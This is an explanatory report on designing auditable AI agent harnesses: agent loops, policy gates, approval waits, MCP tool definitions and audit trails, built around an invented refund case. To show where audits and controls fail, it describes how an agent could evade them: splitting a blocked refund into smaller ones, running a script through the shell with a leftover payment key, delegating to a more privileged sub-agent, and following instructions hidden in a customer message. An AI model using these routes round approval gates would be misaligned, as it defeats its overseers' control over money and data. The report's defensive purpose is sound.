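# Agent Loops, Tool Registries and Audit Records: Building and Judging Auditable AI Agents

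## What happens in an agent run and what an audit asks about it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can delete files, send messages or pay out money. A run is the agent's work on one task, from the task's arrival until the agent stops.

An audit uses records to establish what happened in a run, which component did it, on whose authority, and whether the rules allowed it. Whether this is possible depends on choices engineers make much earlier about which software performs the actions, what it records, and who else records the same events.

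### The model and the harness

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a language model as a function, y = LM(c), where c is the context, meaning everything the model receives for one call, and y is the output. Computing this function doesn't open a database or move money. A call also doesn't change the model, so anything meant to influence the next output has to be in the next context.

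Ordinary software, called the harness, does the rest. It builds the context, sends it to the model, reads the output, carries out any action the output requests, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until some condition ends the run. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, use the word harness only for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools, memory and services a scaffold. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, includes the tool interface and context management in the harness. The wider meaning suits an audit better, because a fault in any of this code can change what happens in a run.

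The model requests an action by producing a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input. The harness uses the identifier to match each result to its request. The call is only text until the harness acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *function calling* and Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describe the same division of work. These are vendors' accounts of their own products, but they are good evidence on this point because developers who follow them have to write the executing code themselves.

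Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure and return their results within the same response. The model executes neither kind, but the software that runs server tools belongs to the model provider. The company that deployed the agent therefore learns of a server tool request only when the response arrives, too late to refuse it.

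This design appeals to auditors because actions have to go through code. If every action with an outside effect passes a point that can check and record it, the system has what security engineers call complete mediation. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, requires this of agents in business use. No side effect may occur without a policy gate, which is code that applies fixed rules to allow, refuse or change a proposed action before it runs. The design makes complete mediation possible but does not guarantee it, since a server tool, for example, falls outside the deploying company's gate.

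### A refund of €240

An invented retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests and requires a person to approve any refund above €200. The agent has four tools, which all run in the retailer's own software. They appear in a registry, a catalogue of tools, tool servers or agents that lists what each one is, who published it and how to reach it. (Many companies now connect such tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open protocol that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers.) A customer service employee gives the agent order 7714, whose buyer wants her €240 back. The run takes five model calls and four tool calls.

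| Model call | Output of the model | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: look up order 7714 | Queries the order database and adds the result to the context: a coffee machine, €240, delivered |
| 2 | Tool call: read the customer's message | Fetches the message from the mailbox: the water tank arrived cracked |
| 3 | Tool call: refund €240 on order 7714 | Finds the amount above €200, waits for a supervisor and, once she accepts, instructs the payment provider |
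| 4 | Tool call: email the customer | Passes the email to the mail server |
| 5 | A closing summary with no tool call | Ends the run |

No money has moved when the third model call returns. The harness holds the model's payment request at an approval gate, where the run waits for a person to accept or refuse the proposed action. Alenezi recommends such gates for financial transactions and data deletions. The request, the supervisor's acceptance and the payment are separate events, so a log that records only the request doesn't show that the supervisor accepted it or that the payment was made.

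The retailer is the principal here, the party on whose authority the agent acts. When the supervisor accepts, she adds a named employee's authority to one action. The customer is not a principal, but her message enters the same context as the retailer's instructions. If it contained a line telling the agent to refund double the price, the model would receive that line as text like any other.

Recording software usually stores a run as spans, which are timed records of single operations such as a model call or a tool call. The refund run produces nine spans under a tenth that covers the whole run, and together they form a tree called the trace. Whoever wrote the harness decides whether the wait for the supervisor gets its own span. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) finds that current traces rarely mark approvals, retries and handoffs as phases a reader could identify.

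### Debugging logs and audit records

Engineers mostly collect traces to find faults, and a line showing that the refund tool succeeded in 412 milliseconds may be enough for that. An auditor can do very little with the same line because, without the refund amount, she cannot tell whether the €200 rule applied. More generally, Nian and colleagues point out that if the record omits a field on which a rule depends, compliance with that rule becomes undecidable, however many events the log holds. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice because nobody can add the field afterwards.

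Debugging logs also tend to leave out decisions made by people. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe that the usual engineering tools record data, code versions and metrics but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. They define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to owners, approvals and waivers. Their scheme covers a model's training and deployment rather than an agent's run, but the same requirement applies to agent runs. The record should include the supervisor's acceptance beside the payment it permitted, because an auditor may never find an acceptance that exists only in a chat window.

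A developer reading a debugging log usually trusts the team that produced it, often because it is her own, but an audit record also has to serve someone with reason to doubt that team. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, and it applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. But Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

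An audit is one part of oversight, the ability of people to notice, understand and stop or correct what an agent does. The supervisor exercises oversight while she can still refuse the refund, but the auditor usually reviews it after the money has been paid. A run can be well recorded and still poorly overseen. For example, the record may accurately show the supervisor's click even if she never opened the order. According to Zhao and colleagues, no such record can show what an approver understood.

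### Six questions for the refund

Suppose the retailer's finance department queries the payment three weeks later. Nian and colleagues divide an audit into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. For the refund, it helps to split the context into the task, the information available and the software versions, and to ask directly about authority and completeness. Compliance doesn't need a separate question, because the auditor can determine it by comparing the action and its authorisation with the rule in force on the day of the payment.

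1. What did the agent receive as its task? The harness can answer, because it combined the retailer's standing instructions with the employee's request. The customer-service system should hold its own copy of the request. The exact wording matters. "Refund this customer" means that an employee had already settled the outcome, while "handle this request" left it to the agent.

2. What information did the model have before each output? Only the full context of each call answers this. A list of tool results is a poor substitute, since harnesses select and compress older material, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes. If the harness had trimmed the order record, the model might have proposed €240 without the line showing an earlier partial refund. The harness can store each context, and the model provider may have a second copy. In experiments by Dai, Yang and colleagues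 (2026), in *Hearsay*, one provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' own, byte for byte. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would have developers also log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. That is a much harder thing to record. A stored context establishes what was available to the model and leaves open which part of it made a difference.

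3. What did the agent do? The harness can supply the tool calls with their arguments and results. The payment provider and the mail server can confirm the effects. The answer has to include attempts that failed. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email a policy check blocks and whose altered second version a person approves; without the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell a clean action from a way round the rule. The refund could go wrong more quietly. If the gate had stopped a request for €240 and the model had then requested two refunds of €120, a log of successful calls would show two small payments, neither of which needed approval.

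4. Which versions of the model, the prompt and the tools did the run use? The provider can identify the model, the retailer's deployment system the prompt, and the registry the tools. A registry that lists only today's versions is no help after three weeks, so the run record has to carry the identifiers itself. Alenezi puts all three among the minimum contents of a trace. The harness needs a version number too, since an update can change the available tools or the point at which the loop ends while the model stays the same, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* notes. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its chatbot months after the event. The reviewers need the model version, prompt templates and generation settings that were live at the time, and in many organisations they would have to piece these together from configuration files and email threads.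 The €200 limit also has a version. Had the retailer raised it to €250 the week before, the refund would have needed no approval.

5. Who authorised each action? The two lookups and the email rest on standing permissions that the retailer gave the agent. The refund rests on the supervisor. The system that issued the permissions or took the approval is the one to consult, since the agent's log can only repeat what reached it. Zhao and colleagues work through a constructed case in which a firm's policy requires a prior grant, approved by a person, for every external email with an attachment. For one email the agent's log contains a confirmation click in its own chat interface, and the mail gateway shows delivery, but the server that issues grants has none covering that email. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, click or no click. The firm's policy also ties each grant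 to the recipient and the exact attachment. The equivalent for the retailer is an approval that names the order and the amount. A supervisor who accepted "refund for order 7714" has not demonstrably accepted €240.

6. Is the record complete? The harness cannot settle this alone, because an event that it never wrote down leaves no gap for a reader to notice. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Language models made those judgements from the source code and no person rechecked this particular finding, though two models from different vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and neither found a framework that passed. The same researchers caught a real omission. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding, refused replies from the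 model, for instance because they contained several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. The refused calls never ran, so no action went missing. But an auditor looking for a blocked €240 request ahead of two €120 refunds would have found nothing.

The retailer's auditor can use the payment provider's statement to test completeness because neither the agent nor its harness writes it. Following the reasoning of Zhao and colleagues, one refund above €200 with no matching entry in a complete approval log is enough to refute the claim that a person approved every large refund. If part of the log is missing, the absent entry doesn't show that the refund went unapproved. To support the claim, she has to match every large refund on the statement to an approval and have grounds for believing that the agent had no other way to pay.

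## The common agent loop and how widely it is shared

The auditor in the refund case still needs reason to believe that the agent had no other way to pay. The auditor can look for this in the code of the agent loop, which determines which requests run, when a person must approve them and what gets logged. Many current agents use versions of the same loop, so it helps to go through one in detail before comparing products.

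### The loop step by step

Alenezi sets out a generic loop as an algorithm. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
state ← start(goal)
repeat at most K times:
    context ← build_context(state, memory, policies)
    plan ← ask_model(context)
    if plan breaks a policy:
        plan ← repair(plan)
    if plan is a tool call:
        result ← run_tool(plan)
        update state and memory with result
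    otherwise:
        return plan as the final answer
    if state says stop:
        return a summary of progress
return fail_safe(state)
```

The context contains the task, the results so far and the policies, but the model may not follow policies given only as text. The loop therefore checks the model's plan against the same policies in code before anything runs.

The harness runs each tool, preferably in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. After each tool call, it updates the state and checks whether to stop early. If the run reaches its limit of K steps, a fail-safe routine ends the run and can pass the case to a person.

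This version has three gaps for an audit. No step writes a trace. The algorithm writes to memory, but memory holds what the agent may need later, and the write happens only after a tool has run, so a blocked request for €240 would leave no record.

The algorithm also has no step that waits for a person. The fail-safe routine may notify someone about the case, but only after the refund has gone out.

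Finally, the loop runs a repaired plan without checking it again. If the repair routine turns the forbidden €240 refund into a €240 voucher, the loop doesn't check whether the agent is allowed to issue vouchers.

Alenezi's text requires a trace of every run, human approval for high-risk actions, and limits on tokens, time, tool calls and money. The pseudocode omits most of these requirements, so the version below adds them.

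```
 1  state ← start(task, principal, versions, limits); log state
 2  repeat at most MAX_STEPS times:
 3      if a limit is reached or someone has asked to stop: leave the loop
 4      context ← build_context(state)
 5      reply ← ask_model(context); log context and reply
 6      if reply has no tool call: log "finished"; return reply
 7      for each call in reply:
 8          verdict ← check_policy(call, state)
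 9          log call and verdict
10          if verdict = ASK:
11              save state; answer ← wait_for_person(call)
12              verdict ← check_policy(call, state, answer)
13              log answer and verdict
14          if verdict = ALLOW:
15              log "starting"; result ← run_tool(call)
16          else: result ← refusal with its reason
17          log result; state ← update(state, call, result)
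18  log the reason for stopping; return fail_safe(state)
```

The loop no longer has a repair routine. When the check fails, the model receives the refusal as a result (line 16) and can propose another call, which goes through the same check. The log keeps the refused request, so an auditor can see that a blocked €240 refund came before two refunds of €120. The loop can also prevent this kind of splitting, because the check receives the state and can add up all refunds on the same order.

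Line 12 repeats the check after the approval because the situation may have changed during the wait. If the supervisor takes a day to answer, a colleague may already have refunded order 7714 by hand. Any verdict other than ALLOW on this second check counts as a refusal, including a second request for approval.

If the harness crashes after instructing the payment provider but before logging a result, the "starting" entry in line 15 shows that a payment was attempted and that its outcome is unknown. Without that entry, the log would show no payment attempt. On restart, the harness should check the payment's status with the provider before trying again. Alenezi also wants tools to be idempotent, which means that sending the same request twice has the same effect as sending it once.

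Besides ending the process, the fail-safe routine has to hand over a list of what the agent has already done and what remains. For example, if the refund run hits its limit after the third model call, the customer has her money but no email. If an agent's closing reply goes straight to a customer, line 6 also needs a policy check, because that reply has an effect outside the system too.

Even this version depends on the tool call arriving complete. When a model's reply is cut off at the length limit, Pi, a small open-source coding agent, runs none of the tool calls in it, because arguments recovered from a partial reply can look valid even when something is missing.

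### From ReAct to current agents

The loop goes back to ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning, proposes an action and reads the result before it reasons again. Early systems often had to extract the action from free text, which Alenezi describes as fragile. Structured tool calls have since replaced much of that extraction, but the order of steps is the same.

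Several studies from 2026 examine how common the loop is by reading source code, which is better evidence than documentation because the code shows what a product does when it runs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of finished products. It compares eleven harnesses, most of them in releases from July 2026, along seven dimensions, including loop design, tools and permissions. Ten can write code themselves, among them Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The eleventh, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents.

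All eleven agents use some variation of ReAct, and nine run the plain cycle of model call, tool call and result. Aider, one of the older coding agents, instead applies the model's edits, checks the code for errors and sends any failures back to the model, at most three times by default. A program's size is a poor guide to how its loop works. Mini-SWE-agent, a research system, has a core of about 100 lines of Python, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of the additional code in the large products handles safety, recovery, user interfaces and extensions.

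In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) found more variety among 13 open-source coding agents, chosen from 22 candidates and each analysed at a fixed version of its code. Seven use the ReAct cycle as their main structure. The rest range from Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, to Moatless Tools, which searches a tree of possible fixes. Eleven of the 13 combine several patterns, such as a plan followed by a ReAct cycle for each part.

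Much of the difference probably comes from which systems each study selected. Rombaut's sample leans towards research systems for benchmarks, and it excludes Claude Code because Anthropic has not published the source. Barbaste and colleagues include Claude Code, but they worked from a copy of the source that began to circulate in March 2026, and the current product may differ. *Pairing Matters* (2026) covers six harnesses, chosen partly for variety, and four of them follow the loop. Several systems appear in more than one of these studies, so the counts cannot be combined into a larger sample.

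These three studies cover coding agents almost exclusively, and they provide good evidence that the loop is standard in those agents. They only suggest that an agent that handles refunds would use the same loop, although it also has to feed results back to a model.

The products share the loop's design but not its code. Barbaste and colleagues searched roughly four million lines of code for imports of general-purpose agent frameworks, such as LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, and found none in the code that runs the agents. Even Gemini CLI does not use Google's own frameworks. Each team wrote its own loop, so an auditor cannot judge all the products by inspecting one popular library, and a fault in one loop may not exist in another.

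### Intercepting, pausing and limiting a run

A company that adopts an existing harness needs hooks, which are places where its own code can intervene. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), hooks turn a tool call from something the model selects into a step that the harness monitors. The source code shows that harnesses differ greatly in what they give builders. The table draws on the comparison by Barbaste and colleagues.

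| Harness | What can stop or change a tool call | Limits on a run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Hooks and permission rules | Turn limits for sub-agents; the main loop ends when the model ends its turn |
| Codex | Hooks, plus rules that allow a command, forbid it or ask the user | Token budget for each thread |
| Gemini CLI | Eleven kinds of hook | 100 turns per session by default |
| Mistral Vibe | Hooks that deny a call or rewrite its input | Turns, tokens and price |
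| Hermes | Command rules, including a short list that its auto-approve mode cannot switch off | 90 iterations by default |
| OpenCode | Hooks, plus rules that allow, ask or deny | No step limit by default |
| Pi | Extensions that veto a call or change its arguments | None, by design |
| Mini-SWE-agent | An optional confirmation mode | Steps, model cost and running time |

Hooks are one area where products have clearly become more similar. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of the harnesses in April and again in July 2026, and by July Codex offered hooks with almost exactly the same names as Claude Code's. A company could plausibly carry some of its checking code from one product to the other, but it would still have to test that hooks with the same name run at the same point in the loop.

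When a hook can rewrite a tool call, the order of the rewrite and the permission check also matters. Mistral Vibe applies the rewrite first, so the check applies to the final input. If another system let a hook change the amount after the check, the log could show permission for €150 while the provider received €240.

An agent that pauses for a person's answer may need to save the pending call to disk. A terminal program can wait for its user to press a key, but a supervisor may answer a refund request the next morning, after the server has restarted. OpenCode stores pending work as entries in its message log and takes the next one from there after a restart. OpenHands, another open-source agent, writes every event to a file and can rebuild a conversation from those files.

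Some agents run when nobody is available to approve their actions. Claude Code automatically denies requests from background sub-agents that would normally prompt the user, and OpenCode rejects such requests in unattended runs. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every action, which its developers intend for scripts. Because the same product can run with or without supervision, the log has to record which mode was used. Otherwise, an auditor cannot tell whether a missing approval was due to a fault or a setting.

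Developers can also build on a kit such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph, Google's Agent Development Kit or Microsoft's Agent Framework. All of them change quickly, and a few trials on the version in use will tell a builder more than a list of features:

- Refuse a call in a hook and confirm that nothing reaches the tool. Repeat this with a sub-agent and with a tool that the model provider runs.
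- Rewrite an argument in a hook and see which version the permission check and the log contain.
- Kill the process while an approval is pending, restart it and count how often the action runs.
- Set the limit to one step and have the model request two actions in one reply.

### Testing the claim of convergence

Alenezi argues that the industry is converging on standard agent loops, registries and auditable controls. Alenezi bases this claim on public materials from Salesforce, Kore.ai, TrueFoundry, ZenML and LangChain, which all sell or maintain software for building and running agents. The paper's reference list has one website entry for each. Alenezi treats these materials as grey literature, meaning publications outside peer review, and warns that vendors stress strengths and leave out failures.

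Such pages are reasonable evidence of what vendors want to sell. If several vendors advertise audit logs, they probably expect customers to ask for them. The pages cannot establish that the logs are complete, that customers switch them on, or that another vendor's software can interpret them. The pages also come from a single period, so five similar descriptions do not show convergence, which would mean that products have become more alike over time.

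The five vendors are also less similar than the conclusion suggests. Alenezi's table comparing them lists registries and audit logs for only two, TrueFoundry and Kore.ai, and doesn't list an agent loop for any of them. ZenML's entry describes workflows as directed acyclic graphs, which contain no cycles, so an agent loop would have to run inside one of the steps.

Source code is a better test, and the results differ across the three parts of the claim. The studies of coding agents support the part about loops.

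The evidence on registries is mixed, partly because the word has two meanings. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) studied 70 agent projects of many kinds, 67 of them open source, from a list he closed on 23 March 2026. AI agents helped search the code, and human researchers made the final judgements. When researchers re-examined 15 of the projects, their coding agreed with the original in 94% of the fields before discussion. Wei reports that most tool systems use a registry, but this can be a list inside one program that connects tool names to functions. Barbaste and colleagues found that every harness in their sample had built its own registry. The word can also mean a catalogue outside the program, which an auditor needs in order to find out who published a tool and in which version.

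Auditable controls are less widely shared than the agent loop. Wei finds that moderate isolation of running tools is common but high-assurance audit is rare. His comparison also contradicts the assumption that governance matures as capabilities grow. Dai and colleagues similarly found that none of sixteen frameworks kept a record an outsider could check. Hermes, for example, has some 640,000 lines of code and a long list of safety rules but no append-only audit log, which is a log that software can add to but not change.

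Alenezi is therefore right about the loop, at least for coding agents. Registries are a common programming technique, but much less is known about shared catalogues. Vendors advertise auditable controls, but few open projects have built them to a high standard.

### Complete mediation and the shell

A good loop is of limited use if actions can bypass it, and complete mediation is meant to prevent that. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) lists three assumptions behind this guarantee. A correctly working checkpoint must sit on every path to execution, the cryptographic keys must be intact, and the action that runs must be identical to the one that passed the check. The book is a conceptual preprint and reports no measurements, but the list is useful because each assumption can fail separately.

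The refund tool can meet these conditions because it does one thing, which its arguments specify. A gate can check the order number and amount against a rule and pass on exactly those values.

Suppose the retailer also gives its agent a shell, a tool that runs any command on a server, so that it can prepare weekly reports. The agent writes a short program to a file and uses the shell to run it. The program sends a refund instruction for each of the 300 orders in a list, using a payment key that someone left in the server's settings. The trace contains two successful tool calls, one that saved the file and one that ran it, and neither includes an amount, an order number or the word "refund".

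The harness mediated both calls, but the gate still did not check the 300 payments. The gate checks a command, whose effects depend on what it starts. No fixed rule can predict those effects in general, because they depend on the program, any files it reads and the answers it receives from other servers.

Tools that run shell commands or scripts are normal in coding agents. The shell is mini-SWE-agent's only tool. Codex can let the model write tool calls as code, and OpenCode has an experimental mode in which a single tool runs scripts that call many others. Calling tools from a script can still be compatible with complete mediation if each inner call returns to the harness for its own check, but not if the script can reach the network directly.

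Developers have tried to improve the gate. OpenCode breaks a command into its grammatical parts, so that permission for one git command does not cover all the others. Hermes undoes common ways of disguising dangerous commands, then searches for 47 dangerous patterns. These checks catch many accidents and simple attacks, but they are much weaker against a harmful program with a harmless name.

Limiting what a command can reach is more reliable. Codex can run commands without network access and with most of the file system read-only. Gemini CLI removes passwords and access keys from a command's environment before running it. If the retailer's shell had had no payment key and no route to the payment provider, the 300 refunds would have failed. The gate would then work, because the refund tool would again be the only way to issue refunds.

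Many builders have to set up operating-system isolation themselves. Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw and Pi come without it, and Claude Code offers it as an option. Pi's developers defend their choice by arguing that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That is a fair warning, but the choice means that every user who needs isolation has to set it up.

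Sub-agents can open another path around a permission gate. Alenezi describes an agent that is not allowed to perform an action and asks a second agent with wider permissions to do it. The second agent's calls have to pass a gate too, and that gate has to check on whose behalf the request was made. Codex passes the parent's sandbox and command rules on to its sub-agents. In OpenCode, a sub-agent inherits the parent's prohibitions but not its other rules.

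When an agent has a shell, the auditor needs more than the tool-call log, which can show that a command ran but not what it did. She also needs the contents of the program when it ran, a record of the network connections it made, and the logs of the systems it connected to. Without these, she can still read the payment provider's statement, but she may be unable to connect the 300 refunds to the run that caused them.

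### Limits on steps, time and money

Limits keep a faulty run from going on forever, and each kind of limit bounds something different. Suppose the retailer drops the approval rule for small claims and allows refunds of up to €500 each, with a limit of 20 steps per run. The most that a run can pay out is:

steps × refunds per step × largest refund = 20 × 1 × €500 = €10,000

A typical run will pay one refund, but the 20-step limit caps the total at €10,000 at best. Many harnesses carry out several tool calls from one reply, so if the limit counts replies rather than calls, the total can be higher. With three refunds in each reply, 20 steps allow €30,000.

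Products also count steps differently. Mini-SWE-agent counts model calls. Hermes allows 90 iterations but does not count those that use its code-execution tool, and the effects of these actions are the hardest to see. It also lets an agent start three sub-agents at once, each with a limit of 50 iterations. An auditor has to find out whether those iterations count toward the parent's 90.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) shows how this complicates even a controlled experiment. The study limited two harnesses, Goose and OpenHands-SDK, to 40 turns. The test platform had no such setting for OpenCode, so its runs had only a time limit.

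Time limits stop runs that hang, but they do little to prevent damage, since the 300 refunds in the shell example might take only a minute. A time limit also has to exclude the wait for an approval, or the run will time out when a supervisor is slow to respond.

In coding agents, a price limit generally caps the cost of model calls, so it usually doesn't limit the payments an agent makes. A run that uses €2 of computing can pay out €10,000 and stay well under a price limit of €5.

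The retailer therefore needs a separate limit on the money the agent moves, say €1,000 per run. The policy check has to compare each refund with what remains of the limit and deduct any approved amount in the same operation. Otherwise, with €500 left, two simultaneous refunds of €400 could both pass the check and go through. If a payment request times out, the refund amount should stay deducted until the provider confirms that no money moved.

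A limit on each run does not cap the total refunded. Fifty runs in a day could pay out €50,000, and someone who notices the limit can split a large claim across several conversations. The retailer therefore also needs daily limits for each customer and for the agent as a whole. These are better enforced in the retailer's payment service, which can count every refund it sends, whichever run or program requested it. The harness is less suitable because each run may have its own copy and a shell command may bypass it.

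## Describing and registering tools and agents

A rule such as "no refund above €200 without a supervisor" works only while the refund tool behaves as it did when the rule was written. If the tool starts treating amounts as euros instead of cents, the same rule can allow refunds far above €200. People who build or audit an agent therefore need to know what each tool is, who supplies it and whether it has changed.

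In the refund example, all four tools ran in the retailer's software. Suppose the retailer replaces its refund tool with one that its payment provider offers through a remote MCP server, a program on the provider's machines. The part of the harness that connects to this server is the MCP client. The retailer can still check every call before sending it, but the provider now writes the tool's description and can change the tool's code at any time.

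### What a tool definition contains

An MCP server describes each tool in JSON, a text format for structured data. The provider might define its refund tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "title": "Refund an order",
  "description": "Refunds a paid order to the original payment method.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
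      "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000,
                  "description": "Amount in euro cents" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "refund_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["refund_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true,
                   "idempotentHint": false, "openWorldHint": true }
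}
```

The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool. The two schemas define the fields of the input and output and the values each field allows. They use JSON Schema, a general standard with ready-made checking software, so a program can reject a refund of €600, or one without an order number, before any money is paid. The schema does not contain the price of order 7714, so the provider's code has to check that the refund does not exceed it.

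The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs and to return results that match their output schema. It only recommends that clients check those results, so a builder who wants that check has to confirm that the client performs it.

A tool's name identifies it only within one server. If two servers offer a tool called `search`, the client has to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix. The Model Context Protocol specification advises against using the server's self-chosen name for this, because two servers can choose the same one. A log entry therefore needs the server's address as well as the tool's name. Tool names should be case-sensitive, so `refund_order` and `Refund_order` can be different tools.

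### What the hints are worth

The last part of the definition contains four optional hints about the tool's behaviour. In MCP, a missing hint defaults to the riskier value.

| Hint | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | It makes changes | Skip the confirmation for a read-only tool |
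| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something or only add to it | They can destroy | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It is not safe | Retry a safe call after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties or content | It does | Treat the output as possibly hostile |

The server's author writes these hints, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it had no reason to trust. In a post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explain that the compromise was to treat every annotation as a hint, which clients must distrust unless they trust the server. They add that most clients treat installing a server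 as a sign of trust, which weakens the safeguard considerably.

Even an honest provider could fill in the hints in a way that misleads the retailer. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so the provider could reasonably call the tool non-destructive, and a client that relied on this hint would skip its warning. None of the four hints covers moving money or whether someone can undo the effect. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post from the maker of a tool that routes MCP traffic, mentions a proposal for three more hints, which would mark tools that access private data, can send data out or have reversible effects.

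Each hint also describes only one tool, while the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The maintainers cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The refund agent has all three, because the order database holds private data, the customer's message is untrusted, and the email tool can send information out. Even if every tool had accurate hints, a message could contain a hidden instruction for the model to email another customer's order details.

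A harness can use hints to detect such combinations and require approval for emails after the agent has read outside text. The maintainers say that hard guarantees require something else, such as network controls or a sandbox. Many servers also omit the hints. The closest production example the maintainers name is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users switch on.

### Listing and calling the refund tool

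The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the definitions of its tools. The harness places these definitions in the model's context. When the model proposes a refund and the policy gate allows it, the client sends a `tools/call` request. In the format of 28 July 2026, the request for order 7714 looks like this, leaving out the host name and access token:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
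Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_order

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "7714", "amount": 24000 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
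        "name": "retailer-agent", "version": "4.2.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the first brace are headers, which other machines on the route can read without opening the message. The rules below come from the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) and *Overview* (2026).

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Accept` | The client can receive a single reply or a stream of messages, and it has to support both |
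| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The version of MCP in use, which has to match the version in the body |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Copies of the operation and the tool name, so that a gateway can route or block the call |
| `id` | Links the response to the request; the client may reuse the number once it has the response |
| `arguments` | The values that the harness passes to the tool |
| `clientInfo` | The client's own account of its name and version, which is optional and which nobody verifies |
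| `clientCapabilities` | Optional features that the client supports; the field is compulsory even when empty |

A server that follows the specification has to reject the shortened request in the July release announcement, because the request's body lacks the protocol version and the capabilities. Builders can copy the complete example that the Agentic AI Foundation publishes instead.

A server can also ask the client to copy chosen arguments into headers. If the provider did this for `amount`, the retailer's gateway could stop any refund above 20,000 cents without reading the body. The provider's server would have to reject any call whose header and body amounts differed, and the gateway's protection depends on that check. MCP allows integers to be copied this way but not decimal numbers, which is one reason to express amounts in cents.

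This format can mislead an auditor. A later call can reuse the `id` of a refund request, so the number doesn't permanently identify that refund. One refund can also appear in the log as two requests, because if the server needs more information, it returns a question and the client repeats the call with the answer and a new `id`.

When a provider refuses a refund under its own business rules, the response can still have the result type "complete", because the exchange has finished. A separate field, `isError`, marks the failure, and a log that omits this field could make the refused refund look successful.

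Finally, neither the tool definition nor the request has a standard field for the tool's version. The server may give its own name and version in the response, but nobody verifies these either. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell from a log of well-formed MCP requests which version of the refund tool paid the customer.

### How widely people use MCP and who governs it

On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced almost half a billion downloads a month for its main software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The Python and TypeScript kits had each passed one billion total downloads. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. The two figures are compatible, but neither publisher explains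 how it counted downloads.

The download totals suggest heavy use by developers, but nobody can convert them into a number of working servers or agents. A company whose test system reinstalls the library 200 times a day generates about 6,000 downloads a month for a single server, while another company can download the library once and run a server for thousands of customers.

Support from other companies is better evidence that MCP has become a standard. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare all endorsed the July release, although they compete with one another and with Anthropic in parts of this market. Anthropic also lists over 950 servers in its directory for Claude. These are vendors' own statements and provide little evidence of quality, but a builder can reasonably expect a new agent product to accept MCP tools.

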